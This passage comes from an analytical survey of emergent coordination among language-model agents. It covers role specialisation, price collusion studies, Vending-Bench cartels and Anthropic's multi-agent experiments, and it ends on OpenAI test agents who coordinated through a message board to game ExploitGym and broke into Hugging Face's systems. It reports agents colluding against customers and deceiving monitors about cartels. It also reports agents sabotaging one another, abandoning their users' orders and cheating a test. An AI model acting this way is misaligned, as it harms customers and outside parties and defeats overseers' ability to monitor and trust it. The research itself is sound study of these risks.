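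The researchers measured specialisation with a "lock-in score" that has a maximum of 1. It reached 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills, and 0.985 when the designers supplied the beginnings of the roles by making each group of six better at a different good from the start.

The production rules also rewarded specialisation in both cases. Agents became more skilled at making a good as they spent more time on it, and higher skill meant more output. Under these rules, an agent that starts with equal skills and always makes one good produces about 3.47 units in round 30. An agent that always divides its time between two goods produces about 1.43 of each, or 2.86 in total.

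Each agent also went through a sequence of steps that simulated emotion, moral judgement and social identity before it acted. Removing these steps barely changed the lock-in score of DeepSeek-V3 agents (0.979 instead of 0.971), so they did not cause the lock-in. They did affect who tried to influence whom. Without them, proposals from one family to the other fell from 6.9% to 0.7% of all proposals.

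A more basic problem is that a high lock-in score need not mean specialisation. The paper defines the score in two ways, both using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. One definition compares an agent's division of time with its skills. An agent that starts with equal skills and always divides its time equally would get a perfect score without specialising at all.

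The other definition compares an agent's skills with what it wants to consume. An agent that wants equal amounts of all three goods scores about 0.65 if it spends all 30 rounds making one of them, but 1 if it makes all three equally. A village of self-sufficient generalists could therefore score as highly as Ji and colleagues' agents did. To demonstrate a division of labour, the researchers would have to show that different agents kept spending their time on different goods.

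### Roles and traces in a shared world

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, report that agents given almost no instructions allocated roles among themselves. The prompt told them only to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work. The agents worked in groups of three and remembered nothing from one turn to the next. They could keep information only in messages or a shared store, where the text gradually became corrupted and disappeared after about 16 turns.

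Even this minimal set-up hinted that the agents could work together, because the description of one tool said that it found agents "you can collaborate with". Each group also combined at least two models with different habits. Gemini, for example, checked its messages much less often than Claude or Kimi. Any roles may simply have reflected those differences, so the experiment cannot show that identical agents develop different roles.

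How groups organised their store is better evidence of emergent behaviour. Some kept adding to a few long entries, others wrote new entries each turn, and others created hundreds of entries with descriptive names but often never reopened them. Groups with the same combination of models and prompt chose different methods, so neither the models nor the prompt can fully explain the choice.

Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Pal, Wang and Buehler began with identical agents and no assigned roles. The agents built lasting technologies in a shared simulated world, where later agents could copy and improve devices that earlier ones had left behind. This is close to the original sense of stigmergy, in which termites build on what other termites have built. However, the researchers made building in a shared world the task itself, so the agents didn't have to discover that they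 could affect one another. Later agents can also improve earlier designs without any agent specialising.

### Free choice of roles in a fixed speaking order

Communication between agents helps in some tasks but not in others. Eichhorn and colleagues cite one study in which agents solved problems better when prompted to share findings, and another, CooperBench, in which communication did not reliably help agents that were changing the same code.

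*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they choose their own roles. It covered about 25,000 task runs with eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight ways of organising them. The tasks resembled office work, such as reviewing security or planning a migration to a new system. Another language model graded the results for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

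Dochkina reports results for four of the eight arrangements. The scores below come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents.

| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order, see all the work finished so far, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work at the same time | 0.640 |
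| Broadcast | All agents announce what they intend to do, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents decide at the same time, seeing only who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential arrangement scored 44% higher than the shared one, in which agents were free to choose roles but often chose the same ones. A fixed order prevents this because each agent can see which jobs still need doing.

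In larger tests with 16 agents, the sequential arrangement beat the coordinator by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina presents this as an advantage of letting agents organise themselves, but also credits it to agents seeing finished work. The arrangements differ in more than who chooses the roles, because an agent in the sequential arrangement can read, correct and extend all earlier work, while the coordinator's workers act simultaneously and cannot build on one another's results.

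Another of Dochkina's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of role choice by comparing groups of eight agents with free and fixed roles. Free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5%, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Yet GLM-5 still scored 12% higher in the sequential arrangement, where it chose its own roles, than under the coordinator. This suggests that most of the gain came from the speaking order, which the designer fixed. A direct test would keep the order and let a coordinator assign the roles.

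The agents probably did not develop lasting specialisations either. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments. They seem to have divided the work anew for each task, which may be an advantage when tasks vary, since a language model can change roles without retraining.

Self-organised groups kept their quality as they grew, scoring 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, but there was no sign that quadrupling the group improved the results. The test used the simplest tasks, and the scores were already close to the maximum of 1. In the largest groups, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing, which saved the cost of their work.

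## Collusion between language-model agents

Language-model agents may also cooperate against outsiders, such as customers. Some economists doubted that collusion among Q-learners would matter to real firms, because Q-learners need long training. Language-model agents can act as sellers without that training.

### High prices from an instruction to seek profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Each agent set the price of one product for 300 periods. Its prompt contained the product's cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, explain how demand worked or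 reveal that the rival was also a program. The agents could not send each other messages.

With a cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they told agents not to take actions "which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Under the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The first prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

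The hint about cheaper sellers gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether undercutting would sell more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed which strategies the agents considered.

Prompt wording mattered even more in auctions where two agents bid for the same item. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%, close to the competitive result of zero.

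The effect also appeared with a newer model when the researchers repeated the pricing experiment in 2026, using GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, but the collusion index, which is based on profits, was only 0.43. It would have been about 0.89 if both sellers had always charged 1.79. In some runs, the sellers must have charged different prices or gone above the monopoly level, so customers paid more without the sellers gaining much.

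DeepSeek-V3.1 colluded less when Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices were again higher with the first prompt, exceeding the competitive level in 76% of runs but the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

A shopkeeper could not learn any of this by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

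### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether such sentences affected prices. They went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and had the agent choose its price again.

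Over 3,024 trials, the warning raised prices by an average of 0.039. Plans to undercut the rival lowered them by 0.038. In both cases the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. The warning had less effect under the first prompt (0.020) than under the second (0.058), probably because agents with the first prompt were already trying to avoid price wars.

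The evidence that agents punished undercutting is weaker. A fall of 0.10 in the rival's price led an agent to lower its own by about 0.01 in the next period under the first prompt, and by about 0.002 under the second. Responses this small would hardly deter undercutting, although these are averages and a large price cut might provoke a stronger response. The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war that their rival would not have started.

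If threats sustain high prices, agents that care less about the future should charge less. Fish and colleagues therefore told agents using the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. But the instruction didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit. Even an agent that valued the next period's profit half as much as the current period's would have a reason to keep its price high in this market.

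### Dividing the market

Agents can also collude by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two goods, and the price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. In the main version, the first firm could make good A for 40 and good B for 50, while the second firm's costs were reversed.

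The table shows what theory predicts for this market. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| | Profit per firm | Price of each good | Customers' gain per good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms make both goods and compete | 1,444 | 63 | 1,344 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper good | 1,800 | 70 | 900 |

Dividing the market is a social dilemma for the firms. If one firm resumed making 20 units of the other's good, its profit would rise from 1,800 to 2,000 until its rival responded. Under grim trigger, the division holds only if d is at least (2,000 − 1,800) / (2,000 − 1,444) ≈ 0.36.

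The agents had 50 rounds, did not know when the game would end and could not communicate. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one good, and customers' gains fell to about 73% of the competitive level. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were almost equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the six models tested could divide markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm customers.

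Each firm specialises in what it can make most cheaply, and both earn more. This would be a successful division of labour in a team with a shared goal, but here it is collusion, because customers depend on the firms to compete.

Lin and colleagues observed that firms never returned to a market they had left, and concluded that the agents expected retaliation. But because no firm returned, they could not observe whether its rival would have retaliated. Agents that repeated what had recently been profitable would also have stayed away. Forcing one firm back into the other's market would help distinguish the two explanations, much as forced price cuts did with Q-learners.

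### When sellers differ

Most of these markets contained two copies of one model with the same instructions, but real competitors are likely to differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a simulated market, mostly using DeepSeek-R1. They made agents more or less patient by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

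| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
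| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and information fit the theory of repeated games, in which threats work only if agents are patient and can see what others did. The results for Q-learners are less informative, because the experiments lasted only 1,000 periods and Q-learners need far longer to settle on a strategy.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* seems to contradict these findings. It tested four-seller markets using small models from four companies, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. Four sellers had colluded only weakly in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, but here markets of four identical agents had a collusion index of 0.79 with Claude and 0.72 with Gemini. The index for DeepSeek markets was 0.24. GPT markets earned no more than competitive profits because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

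On average, mixing models did not significantly change how collusive markets were. Mixed markets with Gemini sellers were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest price. Mixed markets with Claude sellers were less collusive, because Claude cut its prices when its rivals did. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling.

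Much of the disagreement about the number of sellers may come from the choice of model. In the four-seller market used in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a price 11% above the competitive level gives an index of about 0.29, close to the 0.24 of its DeepSeek sellers. Keppo and colleagues also used a DeepSeek model, although a different one. The same percentage above the competitive price means less collusion in a larger market, because the gap between competitive and monopoly prices grows with the number of sellers. The monopoly price is 54% above the competitive price in the four-seller market, compared with 31% in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market.

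Findings on mixing differ largely because the researchers varied different things. Keppo and colleagues weakened collusion by changing sellers' goals or what they could observe. When the researchers changed only model size, prices stayed high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, sellers ran on different models but had the same goal and the same record of past prices. A regulator therefore could not rely on firms choosing different models to disrupt collusion.

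Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to its market, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw a full record, including the rival's prices, and chose one price each period could keep prices high even when the goods were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and updated only at intervals, such as every 25 periods. At each update, they assigned probabilities to a range of prices, and a program then drew prices using those probabilities. These agents' prices moved towards the competitive level. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference lowered prices.

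In both studies, rivals could often profit by undercutting a seller that set a high price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini sellers in mixed markets earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Bichler and colleagues found that agents using a full record could set a high price that a rival learned to undercut. These agents then sometimes lowered their own price briefly to win back customers. Prices in such markets can stay high without a stable agreement or effective punishment.

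### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through prices or quantities. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents can also send messages. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The prompt puts more pressure on agents than a plain instruction to seek profit. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests, quotes the version for Claude Mythos Preview, which threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

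Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there while competing with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. A later version, Opus 4.8, still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The improvement did not last, as Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

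NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so a monitor that read only the messages would have seen a refusal to collude.

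Agents that made agreements often broke them. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, says GPT-5.6 Sol bought drinks for $1.50, persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

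Agents may continue to collude after their original reason for doing so is gone. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of agents that had to check each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, which was 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. Messages could hold only 200 characters, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. But each correct judgement of the partner's work earned 10 points, and accepting it was usually correct.

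Cahyono waited until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, saved their history, and restarted from it under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work. Each model had 15 saved histories.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
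| Reward stops, and a notice tells the agents | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |

The habit clearly depended on memory, but different models relied on different parts of it. Luna dropped the habit when it lost the record of past messages, while DeepSeek kept it after losing any one part of its memory. The penalty probably had a weak effect because it only cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting good work, and rejecting good work earned nothing either. As long as the partner's work was usually good, agents had little to gain by returning to the rules.

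Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended mutual acceptance if the reward had stopped, because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both were new. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model. Q-learners also lost most of their collusion when they met new partners, but then relearned it.

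"Collusion" may be too strong a word for what these agents learned. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, experienced agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had apparently learned to accept a summary when the full log was unavailable, rather than to approve bad work. The persistence may also not extend to prices. Cahyono tried two market experiments, but fresh agents did not start out competing, so there was no competitive behaviour for agents to return to.

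### Testing remedies

The simplest remedy is to forbid collusion in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, and in Garra's experiment a warning lowered prices, though not to the competitive level.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with enforced rules in the Cournot market used by Lin and colleagues. The public rules defined violations, penalties and how a firm could return to good standing. One program checked the market's results for evidence of coordination, and another applied the penalties. The agents still chose their own quantities.

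Without rules, 50% of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. Enforced rules reduced this to 5.6%, while a ban without enforcement brought no reliable improvement. Three of the six pairings combined models from different companies, and these colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The drop under enforcement is strong evidence that penalties can change behaviour, but the researchers also judged collusion from the pattern of production in the market, so agents might have learned to avoid patterns that triggered penalties while still producing less than under full competition.

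Garra tested two other changes with DeepSeek-V3.1. Subtracting a colluding firm's expected damages from its profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the prompt that had led to higher prices. Adding a third seller that priced at random pushed prices below the competitive level for such a market. Real firms have little reason to enter a market and price at random, so damages are the more practical remedy.

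## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Most of the language-model agents described so far made brief decisions in artificial games. The experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 included tasks in which agents worked on software for hours, each on its own virtual machine.

All the agents were Claude models, usually identical copies of one model. Anthropic ran its test of conflicting orders 120 times per model and a test of group decisions 400 times per model, but some of its most striking figures come from a single run. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, notes that Anthropic released no formal paper or code. The figures can therefore show that a behaviour occurs, but not how common it is among agents in general.

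### Searching for security flaws

Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw they reported was new and valid. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned sections of each project's core code. Anthropic measured the work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

The table shows results for the model Mythos Preview. The last two rows follow from the first two and from Anthropic's estimate that about half of the group's finds were outside the core code.

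| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 100,000 | 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | 200,000 | 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code. The group did somewhat better on these rough numbers, but the other method found only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the group's advantage came from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find.

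Cooperation probably added little within the same code because the agents did not depend on one another's work. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that when a flaw is in one piece of code, an agent that reads that piece can find it alone. Anderson expects cooperation to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for.

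Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But 12 is more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found, so their search added only nine flaws to the group's 266. The overlap was small partly because the independent agents found so few flaws, and partly because half of the flaws the group found were in code that those agents had not been told to search. The group was also still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that many remained and that two searches of the same code could easily find different ones.

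The agents in the group specialised in particular types of search and built their own tools. Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialisation will eventually outperform uncoordinated searching, but it does not report how strongly the agents specialised or how much this helped. Testing a group that could search anywhere but had no forum would show how much of the advantage came from being free to choose where to search alone.

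### Building a game together

Agents that write one program together depend on each other much more. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a set of proposed changes that takes effect only when someone merges it. If two agents change the same lines differently, their requests conflict, and someone has to reconcile them before both can be merged.

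Anthropic used two measures of coordination. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end. Code sharing measures how much an agent worked on files that other agents had also written. It is the average share of each file that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote a larger share itself.

Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and others wrote the rest. The agent's code sharing is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it had written half of each file, its code sharing would be 0.5. An agent that mostly keeps to its own file therefore can't score highly by making a few small changes to someone else's.

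Agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. Many requests conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Both models' merge rates fell steeply as groups grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. They divided the work by territory, much like the reinforcement-learning cooks who each made soup in their own half of the kitchen. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents avoided one another rather than learned to work together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

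The games were poor with every model, even those that coordinated better. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, their interfaces were hard to understand, and they were very difficult to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which neither measure of coordination captures.

Telling the agents which types of team to form, or naming one agent chief executive, also made little difference. This is weak evidence against central control, because the prompt gave the chief executive a title but not necessarily any power. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that a real manager would need the power to cancel work, control budgets and keep the authoritative list of tasks.

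### How similarity helps and hurts

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of one model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with exactly the same name. Anthropic saw similar behaviour elsewhere:

- Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, but several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
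- When Anthropic asked a group to create impressive things individually, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. They could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the context they have seen. When all three match, the agents act alike even with a huge range of options.

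This makes it harder for them to divide work, as with the two programmers who had to pick different jobs, but it helps them agree. If two copies each pick option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, they match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82) and differ 18% of the time.

Copies can match every time by always choosing the same option, but they can never be sure of differing. With K options, their best chance of choosing different ones is 1 − 1/K, which they get by choosing completely at random. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, apply this to two copies that must divide eight jobs without communicating. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must differ when eight jobs remain, then six, four and two. The chance of that is at most

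7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured the effect in 16 language models and 301 people, using 12 open questions, such as one asking for the name of any city in the world. Some participants had to match an unseen partner's answer, some had to differ from it, and others only had to give a valid answer. The table shows how often two answers matched, in percent.

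| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14 | 58 | 36 |
| Match the partner | 31 | 72 | 52 |
| Differ from the partner | 4 | 27 | 8 |

The models understood the task. When they had to give different answers, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing obscure ones, but two copies still matched more than a quarter of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy changed the matching rate by only about two percentage points.

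Adding randomness to the models' output helped them differ but made it harder for them to match. Copies also matched less often, 12% of the time, when Ballestero and colleagues had each one list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Pairing different models, without any special instructions, lowered the rate to 8%. The researchers collected the main data in November 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

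Copies of a model seem to agree largely out of habit. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then used a rule such as choosing the first option, which works only if both agents see the options in the same order, and the researchers had shuffled them.

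Different labels alone may not be enough to make copies act differently. When Yuan and colleagues called one agent the leader and the other the follower, and removed all randomness from their output, the pair never divided the work in time. Both agents kept choosing the same job and changing their choices in the same way.

The researchers then restored some randomness and tried different ways of having the agents reason. Agents that simply chose the most useful action divided the work successfully in 41% of trials. Having each agent predict its partner's choice raised this to 73%, but lowered success from 97% to 87% when both had to choose the same job. The best method was to instruct each agent to work out from the situation how the whole team should act, then take the part its label indicated. This succeeded in at least 99% of trials of both kinds.

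This method made similarity an advantage, because copies tend to work out the same plan and each one can use its label to determine which part to take. However, the agents were also instructed to decide whether a job called for working together or dividing up. This instruction is a modest form of central design, even though nobody assigned particular jobs.

In social dilemmas, similarity makes it more likely that agents all cooperate or all defect. Anthropic saw agents all defect when they had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent had an incentive to send more requests whatever the others did, so a group of different models might also have flooded the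 system. Using copies of the same model made flooding more likely because nothing led any of them to hold back.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, although whether this works would depend on their prompts and their willingness to cooperate. Anderson is more concerned about copies of the same model checking one another's work. If something in a shared environment makes one copy misbehave, it may also affect the copy monitoring the first. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

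### Prices and private facts

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same good, which cost each of them 10, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because full competition would also lead these sellers to charge the same price, about 10. The evidence for tacit collusion would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far prices stayed above cost, or had tested how the agents responded to a forced price cut.

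In other tasks the agents agreed too readily on the wrong answer. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual members held other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one.

In about 85% of episodes, a majority of the Mythos 5 group chose the better option. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of episodes, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they did not pool or use what their members knew. Human groups make the same mistake. People often fail to mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once the others seem to agree. The similarity between the agents is therefore not necessarily the cause.

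Making agents more sceptical would not solve this. Anthropic tested scepticism separately by giving one agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could eventually identify the liar from contradictions. When the scout lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. A more sceptical agent would do better at this task, but it might dismiss the only colleague who knew a decisive fact.

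### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately set up a conflict, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a shared machine that all three could control, and no agent knew about the others at first. The experiment lasted up to four hours.

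Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they responded with sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access to the machine and disguised their own code so that the others would not remove it. The agents automated some of the sabotage, which then kept running without further decisions from them.

The conflict could end in four ways: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the fight continued until time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

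Anthropic's count of truces includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, since they can also use force sooner. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, that model takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. The high rate of truces therefore does not show greater caution in general.

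It is also unclear whether the truces were emergent. The agents' orders did not mention the other agents, but Anthropic does not say whether it had trained Mythos 5 to settle such conflicts. Training can affect how Claude models treat other agents. Some Claude models lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, and Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents.

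In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This left the decision with the people who had given the incompatible orders. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one run, the agent using Rust proposed the contest because it expected to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders.

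## Unplanned cooperation among OpenAI's test agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately found one another without help, whereas Anthropic's researchers had decided which of their agents would share a forum or a machine. The OpenAI agents worked together for days and used the contact to try to cheat on their test. In the process, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their cooperation was also collusion, because it harmed outsiders and OpenAI had meant the agents to work apart.

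OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' messages and transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the week from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their study is observational and has no comparison group, so it provides much stronger evidence of the forms the cooperation took than of its causes.

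### A test that many agents could not pass

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By the investigators' counts, roughly half of the messages and files shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

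Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the code. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

Within hours, agents on the board had found a shortcut to the hidden codes. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Most of their joint work over the following days aimed at getting around that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They could have passed by handing in the codes they already had. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so the others had no easy way to learn that this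 would have worked. Their extensive cooperation did not raise their scores.

### How contact began

The first known message dates from 12 May, during the training of an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that an agent needed a missing file and left a note asking for it on a server that supplied software to many agents. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. In other cases during training, an agent left notes only as reminders to itself, and agents that came across them realised that they were not alone. The agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' laboratory test rarely showed signs of realising this.

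In early July, heavy use by agents knocked out the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. The agents that started work on 7 July had no memory of the old board, but OpenAI had done part of the main model's training while that board existed. Any habit that carried over from May to July must therefore have been in the model's weights, unlike the collusion in Cahyono's experiment, which depended on memory.

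On 8 July, one agent discovered that it could leave text on the new server. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents had started another board about five hours earlier, but they used it far less.

The messages were strings of abbreviations that an outsider could hardly follow, but new agents often seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Similarity between Anthropic's agents led 18 of them to pick the same name for their work.

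### A coordinator that nobody appointed

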